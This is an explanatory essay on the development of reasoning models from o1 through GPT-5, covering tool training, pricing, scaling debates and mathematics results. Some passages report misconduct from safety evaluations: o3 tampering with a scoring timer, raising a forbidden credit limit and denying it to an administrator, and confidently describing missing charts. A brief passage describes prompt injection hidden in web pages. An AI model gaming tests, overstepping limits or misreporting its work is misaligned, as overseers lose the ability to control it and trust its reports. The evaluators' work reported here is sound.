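OpenAI began training reasoning models on ordinary work before o1-preview was on sale. Isa Fulford led the research on a product called deep research. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, she recalled that around the start of 2024 the company was having a lot of success with reasoning models, mostly in mathematics and science. She and a colleague, Yash Patil, thought the same methods might suit people who spend hours looking things up for work, and built a demonstration. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, the team had seen skills from mathematics and code carry over to other subjects, and wondered what would happen if they trained directly on tasks from users' daily lives.

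### Tools added afterwards and tools learned in training

The quick way to give a language model tools is to write a program around it. A person sets the order of the steps and has the model make the decisions at some of them. Josh Tobin, who led deep research with Fulford, had built agents this way at his own startup. He found that the method produced a prototype quickly, but the agents broke down in real use because nobody could foresee every situation. The models were also often poor at the decisions they were given, because they had been trained only on similar-looking ones.

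OpenAI instead gave the deep research model its tools during reinforcement learning. In outline, such training works like this:

1. The model gets a task and starts its chain of thought.
2. When it writes a search query or a piece of code, it pauses while a program carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
3. The model continues with the result in front of it. It can search again, open a page, run a calculation or answer.
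4. A grader scores the final answer, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

OpenAI has not published its exact algorithm, but the standard form is a small extension of the rules used for STaR and R1. Let $x$ be the task, $m_k$ the $k$-th stretch of text that the model writes, and $o_k$ what the tool returns after it. Then

$$\nabla J\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[A\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla\log p\big(m_k\mid x,m_1,o_1,\dots,m_{k-1},o_{k-1}\big)\Big]$$

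where $A$ is the advantage, as in R1's training. The web pages $o_k$ appear only as conditions, so the model is not learning to write web pages. It is learning what to do after reading one. If two attempts out of eight find the answer because the model distrusted its first result and searched again, the second search becomes more likely along with everything else in those attempts. A model that gets its tools after training has never had a reward for that decision.

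The tasks were also broader than o1's. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes tasks ranging from questions with a known answer to open-ended ones with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. A reasoning model graded the answers. This was a way around the shortage of checkable tasks. However, DeepSeek had found that models learn to exploit automatic judges, and OpenAI did not report how often its grader was wrong.

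Fulford recommended scripts for predictable work, and Tobin said that a firm rule, such as never touching a certain database, belongs in ordinary code.

### One search, step by step

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), includes a summary of the model's reasoning on a question from GAIA, a test of real-world questions that usually require several tools. The task is to find the one conference paper published in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2012 that does not mention plasmons (ripples of electrons in a metal), and to name the nano-compound it studies.

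The model began with a general search for nanoparticles in the journal that year, and at one point looked at carbon particles in caramel. Then it found a conference paper about plasmonic crystals, which showed what kind of item to look for. The next page apparently didn't load properly, so the model considered whether the site was blocking it and looked for a saved copy. It found that there were four such papers, all from the spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society. After ruling out those on plasmonics, it looked for the remaining title on a researcher's own website, then searched for graphene and catalysis as possible topics.

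That took 19 searches and page visits. OpenAI cut the record off there to keep the test's answer secret, so it doesn't show whether the model got the question right. A script would have had trouble with this search because a programmer would have had to plan for a page that fails to load, a clue about a materials conference, and the model's decision to approach the list of papers from one contributor's website.

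### Deep research as a product

OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025 to subscribers to its $200 plan, who could send it 100 requests a month. It ran on an early version of o3 adapted for browsing and data analysis. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, it scored 26.6%, against 9.1% for o1 and 3.3% for GPT-4o. On the GAIA benchmark, it answered 67.4% of the questions on a single attempt, against 63.6% for the best earlier system on the public ranking.

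A report took between 5 and 30 minutes. People had found o1-preview's half-minute too slow for everyday use, yet Sequoia Capital's hosts called this product, which was up to 60 times slower, a hit three weeks after launch. One of them said it had become most of her use of ChatGPT. Half an hour is short when the alternative is an afternoon of searching, and ChatGPT sent a notification when the report was ready. Slowness had hurt o1 because people often used it for small tasks, such as emails they could have written themselves.

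o1-preview invented references because it could not look any up, whereas deep research linked its claims to pages that readers could open. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, deep research answered 86% of questions correctly and made false statements on 13%, compared with 55% and 20% for o1. Some of the 13% were not errors, because the test was out of date. For example, deep research sometimes found more of a well-known person's children than the answer key listed.

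But deep research brought back one of o1-preview's faults. It scored 63% on questions whose right answer is "unknown", the same as o1-preview and far below the full o1's 96%. OpenAI also warned that it could struggle to tell authoritative sources from rumours and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. These faults are more serious in a product that writes long reports with footnotes.

Reading the web exposed the model to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page, hoping that a visiting AI will obey them. One attack that included images worked in 18.5% of trials before OpenAI trained the model against prompt injection, and in 2.6% afterwards.

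### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet later the same month. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the company had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its attention to tasks closer to those businesses use language models for.

Users could have the same model answer at once or think first, and developers could cap its thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. Anthropic reported that similar prompts worked in both modes, so customers did not have to learn a new way of prompting, as Hylak had with o1. The model cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, including thinking tokens, which was a fifth of o1's input price and a quarter of its output price. Anthropic also let users read the model's thinking, which OpenAI still hid.

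Anthropic reported the best results to date on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and on TAU-bench, in which a model deals with a simulated customer while using a company's software. It also named several satisfied business customers, as company announcements usually do. An outside review, *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, called the model "less of a reasoning model" than o1, o3 or R1 but still rated it the best choice for most purposes. That description fits what Anthropic had set out to build. But Anthropic didn't publish a version trained the old way for comparison, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been popular with programmers, so the change of emphasis can't fully explain the new model's success.

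### o3 and its faults

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could use every tool in ChatGPT. They could search, run code, read uploaded files and create images. They could also crop or rotate a photograph partway through a chain of thought to read a blurred corner. OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a tool as well as how. According to OpenAI, when a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, o3 can look up the utilities' data, write a forecast in code, draw a graph and explain the main causes. It typically answers in under a minute.

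Tworek dates the real change to o3. The episode notes for his October 2025 interview on The MAD Podcast, *How GPT-5 Thinks*, call o1 "a tech demo good at puzzles" and o3 "the tool-use shift". The podcast wrote those words, but they are closer to the conversation than a reporter's paraphrase. Kowalski adds that Tworek began to trust reasoning models fully only with o3, and valued its persistence in looking for an answer.

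OpenAI's outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks, with the clearest gains in programming, business and creative work. That is a modest improvement for a structural change, since o3 still made four major errors for every five that o1 made. The experts may have chosen questions that o1 could attempt, in which case the comparison would leave out jobs that o1 could not start because it couldn't open a file or a web page.

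o3 also made more things up. OpenAI (2025), in the system card for the two models, reports these results on PersonQA:

| Model | Correct | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

(o1's figures differ from those in the deep research card. OpenAI notes that it tested the latest version of each older model, and that results can vary a little from those at launch.)

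OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it is both right and wrong more often. The figures partly support this. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% and o3 to 8%. For every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got about 12 more right and 17 more wrong. So o3 had mostly lost o1's tendency to give no answer when it didn't know one. OpenAI said more research was needed to understand why.

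A later test suggests that training encourages reasoning models to answer with too much confidence. OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about them, and acknowledged in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that o3 still confidently described the missing pictures 86.7% of the time. The company wrote that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task, or to sound too sure of an answer, because that can earn a high reward. Leaving a contest problem blank earns nothing, so training on such problems does little to teach a model to say when something is missing.

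With tools, a model can cheat as well as bluff. METR found that o3 gamed its tests in about 1% of attempts. In one exercise, when asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer so that the program appeared to take almost no time. Without tools, o1 could have given a wrong answer but could not have altered the timer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a job that needed more than its allowance of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and denied it when an administrator asked.

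### Coding agents

Tools helped most in software development. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and change a project's files, run the tests and respond to failures. Anthropic released Claude Code as a trial alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and said that in early tests the agent had completed some tasks in one pass that take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex CLI, on the same day as o3.

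Mowshowitz had wanted o1 built into the code editor, and agents went further. With o1, a programmer had to collect the relevant files, write the kind of long brief Hylak described, copy the answer back and report what went wrong. An agent collects the files and edits the code itself, and it runs tests to find out what went wrong. This answers much of the complaint that people were asking o1 the wrong way, since the model can now fetch the background they leave out.

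Yet the agents of early 2025 were unreliable, and making them reliable took most of the year. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, dates the change to November 2025, when coding agents went "from often-work to mostly-work". Until then, he found, a programmer could spend most of the day fixing the agents' stupid mistakes. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also dates the change to that month. Its author, who had been programming for almost four decades, wrote a last line of code by hand sometime in late 2025 without realizing it was the last.

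Yann Dubois, who co-leads an OpenAI team that handles the final stages of training, puts the threshold at around December 2025, at least for work inside the company. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the transcript of a 2026 interview, he explains why steady progress can feel sudden. An agent has some chance of going wrong every few minutes, so longer jobs fail more often. The risk compounds with each step, as it does in the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake completes a 50-step job 36% of the time. At 99.5%, it completes the job 78% of the time. That improvement of 1.5 percentage points per step lets the user trust most of the work instead of checking all of it.

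Dubois and Willison explain the improvement slightly differently. Willison credits a year of reinforcement learning on checkable results, with the models trained to work well inside Codex and Claude Code. Dubois says that o1-preview, and even o3, were still mainly optimised for checkable tasks such as contest problems, and that the gains came from applying the same methods to messier work and to usefulness itself. The two accounts are compatible because code is unusual. Repairing a real program is paid work, and tests can still check the result. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore move from contest problems to work that programmers needed and still grade it automatically. Fewer such tests exist for the work of lawyers or managers.

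### GPT-5 and the choice of when to think

With GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT users no longer had to decide when to use a reasoning model. A program called a router chose between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones. Its choice depended on how complex the request was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had written something like "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signs of whether it had chosen well, such as users switching models afterwards. The company had announced in September 2024 that it aimed to make this choice automatic.

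The router was meant to stop ChatGPT from overthinking simple messages, and people no longer had to guess which model to pick for a question. OpenAI reported that the reasoning model did better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. With web search on, its answers to typical ChatGPT prompts were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. On the questions with missing charts, it invented an answer 9% of the time.

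Tworek thought of GPT-5 as roughly "o3.1", and it still needed to become more reliable. At the launch, Dubois had it build an app to teach his partner French. The demonstration had failed in the last rehearsal but worked in front of the audience.

### How many people used them

The best-known figures are those Altman posted on X a few days after GPT-5 launched. The share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%.

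The earlier numbers are more surprising. For nearly four months, Plus subscribers could select o3, with all its tools, at no extra charge, yet 93% of them didn't use it on a typical day. Free users could use o4-mini by pressing a button marked "Think". Part of the later rise came from OpenAI's router, which could now send a question to the reasoning model without the user selecting it. The figures therefore measure how often people received reasoned answers, but not whether they liked or needed them.

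There is some evidence that many users did not want to wait for answers. According to Kowalski, Tworek said OpenAI had learned from users that most of them dislike waiting. In December 2025 Wired reported that the company had stopped automatically routing free users' questions and made the fast model their default again.

Usage looks different among developers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, published a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025, based on more than 100 trillion tokens. Reasoning models' share of those tokens had grown from almost nothing at the beginning of the year to over half. Their share of requests was probably smaller, because they use a lot of tokens. If they use ten times as many per request as ordinary models, they reach half of the total with only one request in eleven. OpenRouter's customers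 are also mostly developers who like to compare models. Still, these customers pay for what they use and could have chosen cheaper models.

In *2025*, his review of the year, Willison (2025) called reasoning a signature feature of models from nearly every other major laboratory.

### The price of an o1-level answer

The earlier sample question, with 2,000 reasoning tokens, cost 14.6 cents on the full o1. The table shows what the same number of tokens would cost at the developers' list prices for later models that matched or beat o1 in mathematics.

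| Model and date | Price per million tokens, in and out | Cost of the question |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | $15 and $60 | 14.6 cents |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | $0.55 and $2.19 | 0.5 cents |
| o3, April 2025 | $10 and $40 | 9.7 cents |
| o3, June 2025 | $2 and $8 | 1.9 cents |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | $1.25 and $10 | 2.4 cents |

Within five weeks of o1's release to developers, R1 was available at about 1/27 of o1's price. OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% in June. GPT-5 looks slightly more expensive than o3 in the table only because the table assumes both use the same number of tokens. If GPT-5 used 50% to 80% fewer, as OpenAI reported, the question would cost between 0.5 and 1.2 cents, about the same as a GPT-4o answer without reasoning in September 2024.

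Token prices fell faster than bills, because an agent that works for half an hour uses far more tokens than answering one question does. Lower prices helped make such agents affordable.

### Which change mattered most

Price is the easiest explanation to rule out for ordinary users, because Plus subscribers paid nothing extra for o3 and mostly ignored it. Price clearly mattered to developers, but R1 was already the cheapest model, and a lower price could not have made it better at requesting actions from other software.

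Automatic model selection had the largest measured effect on how many people got reasoned answers, more than tripling the number among Plus subscribers within days. It could not improve on the reasoning model's own answers, and OpenAI's decision to withdraw it for free users suggests that many everyday questions had never needed a reasoning model.

That leaves tools and wider training, whose effects are hard to separate because OpenAI changed both at once. It used about ten times as much computation to train o3 as o1, and also taught o3 to use tools. A few results allow a rough separation. OpenAI's charts for o3 show about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 25% with them, compared with o1's 9%. The better model therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain on hard academic questions, and tools for the rest. On questions about people, tools contributed more than the better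 model did. o3 answered 59% of the PersonQA questions correctly, apparently from memory, while deep research, which was built on an early o3 and could search, got 86%.

Coding agents are the closest thing to a natural experiment. Claude Code and Codex existed by April 2025 and could already read files, edit them and run tests. They improved between April and November mostly because the models were trained further, though the companies also kept improving the programs around them. Tools made a new kind of work possible, but people couldn't rely on the models to do it until they had been trained on it. METR's trial of o1-preview, in which the model had tools but used them badly, had suggested the same.

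If OpenAI had added a browser and a code interpreter to o1 in September 2024 without further training, that would have fixed the invented links and the stale information, but probably not much else. Tworek is right to emphasize tool use, as long as that includes the training. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that training had to involve tools and how much only had to involve ordinary work, because no lab has published a model trained on one without the other.

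### The retirement of o1

o1 lasted a little over four months in ChatGPT. o3 took its place in the menu on 16 April 2025, and o1 pro stayed on for the most expensive plan until o3-pro arrived in June. Later that April OpenAI gave developers notice of the end of the two original models. It shut down o1-preview in the API on 28 July 2025 and o1-mini on 27 October.

Developers could still use the full o1 for about another year. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers, lists it among old models due to be shut down after 24 September 2026. OpenAI had emailed developers about shutdowns over the next three to six months. The *Deprecation notice* posted on its forum gives 23 July as the earliest date, so the last shutdowns were probably due in late October. By mid-November o1 was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown, which suggests that OpenAI had shut it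 down.

OpenAI has already retired o1, and its successors o3 and GPT-5 both leave the API on 11 December 2026. GPT-4o is older than all three but will remain available longer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back because some subscribers wanted it for creative work, among other things. As OpenAI (2026) announced, it left ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, but developers can use it until 14 January 2027.

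## What the release signalled about frontier development

Customers judged o1 by its usefulness, but people in the field also saw it as a sign of what the leading companies would build next. In 2024 and early 2025, many expected reinforcement learning and longer thinking to drive progress alongside larger pretraining runs. Some thought o1's main purpose was to train its successors. Others expected rivals to copy it quickly, powerful AI to arrive sooner, and models that were good at puzzles to become good at research. Safety researchers saw o1 as a warning because it sometimes deceived people in their tests. By December 2026, most of these expectations had held up better than the product had.

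### Two new ways to spend computation

*Scaling inference*, a post from early 2025, stated the common view that o1 and o3 seemed to have opened a new way of scaling, in which more computation per answer reliably gave better results.

Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that reinforcement learning with large neural networks had been the fashionable method from about 2015 to 2019, after programs learned to play Atari games and Go. Many researchers lost faith in it when GPT-3 did so much without it. o1 brought it back as an addition to pretraining, applied to a model that had already learned from human text. Brown pointed out that AlphaGo had also started by learning from human data, which researchers had come to regard as an impurity.

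In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and on the order of ten times as much to match its scores across three tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI had probably increased the computation used in training by less than 20%. Epoch AI's estimates are rough, and the same method gave multiples from 1 to 100 for Anthropic's models.

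The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and scores on a creative writing test barely changed. Most of the tests have definite answers, as Epoch AI concedes, so the collection probably makes reasoning models look better than they are.

Analysts disagree about how much of the gain came from better training and how much from longer thinking. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared two versions of Claude and found that the training helped a little when the length of thought was fixed. Most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which the training had made useful. Epoch AI compared much the same pair of models and attributed roughly half the improvement to each. The split matters because only longer thinking raises the cost of every answer.

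### The bill for each step

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the price of further progress from the two charts in OpenAI's launch post. Both cover a hundredfold increase in computation. Over that range, more thinking raised o1's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so training has to grow by twice as many powers of ten to give the same gain:

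$$k_{\text{training}}\approx k_{\text{thinking}}^{\,2}$$

Each $k$ is the factor by which that type of computation grows. Training computation must grow ten-thousandfold to match a hundredfold increase in thinking. Later models fit the rule quite well. OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, which is close to the factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ that the formula gives.

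At first, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used for training, because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses a fraction $r$ of the computation spent on pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by $(1+10r)/(1+r)$.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Effect of a tenfold increase on the total training bill |
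|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord uses 1% as an illustrative figure for the reinforcement learning compute of the first reasoning models, relative to their pretraining compute. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the figure for that model had already reached 100%. Beyond that point, further increases in reinforcement learning compute raise total training compute almost proportionally.

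Earlier research suggested that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 needs about 1,000 times as much thinking, which by Ord's rule needs about a million times as much reinforcement learning. For a model like Grok 4, that would use five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected one or two more jumps after GPT-5 and then an end to cheap growth. Companies could still let their models think for longer, but every answer would cost more.

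Epoch AI had forecast a similar slowdown from different evidence. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. Starting from that level, reinforcement learning could not stay cheap for long as it scaled up. Epoch AI expected growth in the compute used for reasoning training to fall from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year, perhaps within a year.

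But Epoch AI thought Ord's conclusion was too pessimistic. In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it argues that a few points on OpenAI's charts are weak evidence, and cites a study in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope. It also objects that the charts have no numbers on the horizontal axis, although Ord reproduces a later version that has them. Its stronger objection is that the price of any given ability falls quickly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Overall, Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year.

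Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, at first sided with Ord. He warned in January 2026, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, that some AI agents already cost about as much per hour as a human engineer. In July he partly withdrew the warning in a sequel, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, because of an analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

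That analysis, Anders Cairns Woodruff's *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* (2026), divides the cost of each task a model completed by what a person would have charged for it. Near the limit of each model's ability, the ratio was about 3%, and it did not rise as newer models took on longer tasks. The 3% may be too low, because models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. Woodruff thinks Ord's method inflates costs. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but Ord's calculation needs a budget of more than $10 because it includes the price of occasional successes on much longer tasks. o1-preview and o1 did cost notably more than other models on the tasks they could do reliably, and their failures were expensive too, but their successors did not stay that expensive.

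The slowdown had not appeared by the middle of 2026. Wiblin reported that, on an index combining about 40 tests, the best models were still improving two to three times as fast as they had before reasoning models. Ord may yet prove right about reinforcement learning, since he allowed for one or two more jumps and no leading company publishes how much it spends. But companies could scale other things too, and Wiblin credits a new pretraining run, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with putting progress about three months ahead of its trend. So o1 revealed a new source of progress, but some people wrongly took it to mean that pretraining was finished.

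### A model made to train other models

In January 2025 the pseudonymous writer Gwern offered a different explanation of what o1 was for: "much of the point of a model like o1 is not to deploy it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its solutions could become training data for the next model. Suppose o1 generates 20,000 tokens while solving a problem, but only 2,000 of them lead to the answer. A company can cut the failed attempts and train a new model on the 2,000. The new model learns to go almost straight to the answer and can use its own reasoning on harder problems, whose solutions train the model after that.

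This is the same training loop as STaR (2022), but with a much more capable model. Gwern also compared it to Go programs, which used slow search to train a network that then played well with hardly any search. On this view, a company would keep its largest reasoning model for internal use and sell smaller ones trained on its output, and Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had sold o1 pro at all. If Gwern was right, o1's speed and price mattered less than its usefulness for training other models.

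Plenty of public evidence shows that the mechanism works. DeepSeek trained the final R1 partly on answers from an earlier version. According to Epoch AI, it had also trained its ordinary chat model, V3, partly on the output of a still earlier reasoning model. Nvidia used data from R1 to train Llama-Nemotron, and Microsoft used data from o3-mini to train Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft's reinforcement learning then took less than 0.01% of the computation used for pretraining, yet the model scored impressively. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI suspects that xAI did something similar, because even the version of Grok 3 that answers without reasoning did well on the 2025 AIME.

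Outsiders soon began to produce data for reasoning models too. In *Import AI 399*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described SYNTHETIC-1, a free collection of 1.4 million tasks with ways to check the answers (Clark, 2025). It included 777,000 mathematics problems, 144,000 coding problems and 70,000 from real software. Clark headed his comment "recursive development is here" because anyone could now use an open reasoning model to produce the data for another.

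It is much less certain that OpenAI used o1 this way. The company has not said that it trained o3 on o1's solutions. On the chart OpenAI showed at o3's launch, o3's scores continue the trend from o1's training, with ten times the computation. More reinforcement learning could therefore explain the improvement without o1's transcripts, though the chart does not rule out their use.

Gwern was right about how the loop works but probably wrong that it would make products an afterthought. Companies now keep some of their strongest models to themselves for a time, and OpenAI's first widely noticed result in research mathematics came from an unreleased model. But selling access has become a major business. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, the industry's revenue had passed $50 billion a year, and Anthropic was probably charging more than twice what its answers cost to produce. That money pays for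 the next round of training. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) treats the balance between serving customers and training models inside the company as crucial for anyone who wants to regulate AI. As of 2026, the leading companies do a great deal of both.

### How quickly rivals followed

*OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* appeared two days after o1-preview. In it, Vladimir Nesov considered what would happen if somebody applied o1's method to a model that anyone could download. He thought this stage of training might eventually run without human labels, which are slow and costly to collect.

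DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. Google released an experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 followed on 20 January 2025, both with published methods, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. The first open model of o1's standard came from a Chinese company, DeepSeek, rather than from Meta, the maker of Llama. By then the cost of making a reasoning model had also fallen sharply. The title of Clark's February newsletter mentions making one from 1,000 samples, which a small university group could afford.

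In June 2026 an OpenAI employee wondered whether the launch post had given too much away. Others replied that the pieces were already public.

The replies are right that the components were already public. Researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting and STaR in 2022. But in its post, OpenAI did not name an algorithm, describe the training problems or explain how it scored the answers, and in late 2024 many outsiders were still guessing that it used tree search. Ord notes that OpenAI had even removed the absolute amounts of computation from the charts, so it had evidently considered what to withhold.

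The post revealed that the approach worked and was still improving, which years of published attempts had not established. For a research director with a limited budget, this may be more useful than an algorithm, because it shows where to spend the money. OpenAI also printed full chains of thought as examples, which showed rivals that successful reasoning included questioning earlier steps and starting again.

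OpenAI's post saved its rivals a few weeks at most, though. Anyone could have tested o1-preview on contest problems, counted its hidden tokens on the bill and drawn much the same conclusion, so OpenAI could have kept the secret only by withholding the model. DeepSeek's preview also came so soon that its researchers had probably begun work before September.

### Forecasts that swung twice

o1 and o3 persuaded many people that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close. As Wiblin recounts, Altman declared in January 2025 that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought it was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that spring, described AI taking over AI research within two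 years, although its writers privately expected things to go more slowly than in their story.

The mood then reversed, and on the forecasting site Metaculus the expected date of AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Wiblin gives several reasons, and the main one concerns how OpenAI trained o1. Enthusiasts had hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to untidy tasks, as training models to follow instructions had a few years earlier, but it mostly didn't. The new models reasoned better but could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had pushed back his own forecast because this closed off one route to very rapid progress.

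Another disappointment was that the world did not have enough chips to increase thinking time from one minute to a hundred for ordinary questions, although going from none to a minute had been feasible. Reinforcement learning was also disappointing because it taught models very little for the computation it used. A model may write hundreds of pages on a problem and learn only whether the final answer was right, not which page contained the mistake.

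Opinion turned again almost as soon as people settled on these explanations. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin found no breakthrough on any of the supposed obstacles. As far as he could tell, companies had used more data and computation and focused their reinforcement learning on coding agents.

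By July 2026, Wiblin had moved his forecast about a year earlier and thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models on human preferences, wrote in March that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence ruling out a transformation within a few years.

Some AGI forecasts changed less than the mood did. Hassabis's January 2025 forecast of AGI in three to five years meant 2028 to 2030. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that he expected it within two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. He had become more confident, but his expected dates had barely changed.

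Two measures suggest that AI improved faster after o1. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. METR finds that the length of software tasks that models can complete now doubles every four months, while it used to double every seven.

However, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated from the data that the index accelerated in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates METR's faster trend to February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning are on that trend. Epoch AI's own fit to METR's data gives October, so such dates are evidently imprecise. Still, something else was probably speeding up progress before o1 arrived.

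Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the speed-up seen on these tests may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, since those are poor targets for reinforcement learning. People who shortened their forecasts because of o1 were right that AI would soon improve faster, but mostly wrong about why it would become useful, since companies had to train models directly for the new tasks.

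### From contests to open problems

OpenAI chose mathematics partly as a way to measure progress. In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki calls it the company's "North Star" for reasoning models. Answers to mathematics problems are easy to check, and the problems can be as hard as one likes and still have a right answer. While the models failed at olympiad problems, everyone could see the gap and knew what to work on.

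In July 2025, less than a year after o1's release, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* interviews the core team of Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. They had spent only two months on the final push. Two months before the contest, a colleague told Brown that he thought the chance of gold was below one in three.

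Olympiad contestants must write full proofs, whereas a program can grade the AIME by comparing a number with the answer key. Wei said that progress on such hard-to-verify tasks excited the team. They avoided the proof-checking language Lean because they wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree. The model thought for around 100 minutes, compared with less than one for o1, and worked on several lines of reasoning at once.

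It solved five of the six problems. On the sixth it gave no answer, even after a great deal of computation. Brown was pleased with this, because mathematicians had complained to him that earlier reasoning models produced convincing but wrong proofs, and they had to search each one for the false step.

Wei still thought research was a long way off. An olympiad problem takes a gifted student an hour and a half, while a research result might take the same person 1,500 hours, a thousand times as long. He considered the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions with a million-dollar reward for each, "still very far away". The argument sounds reasonable, since a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take more than three years at METR's rate of one every four months.

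Ten months later, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, this was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics, and it used a normal chain of thought without any tools. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture, tried them one by one, and persisted with the last.

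Mathematicians suggested that people had missed the result partly because most believed the conjecture was true, so few were trying to disprove it. The proof also borrows a technique from a distant branch of the subject and is very laborious. One mathematician who had started down the same path gave up because success was so uncertain. The time a problem takes people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine that can draw on the whole literature and carry out long, tedious work.

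Wiblin was largely unmoved. He had expected AI to be good at mathematics, was a little surprised that it hadn't done more, and complained that OpenAI had not said how much computation it had spent on problems it failed to solve. Information published that autumn addressed most of these points. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

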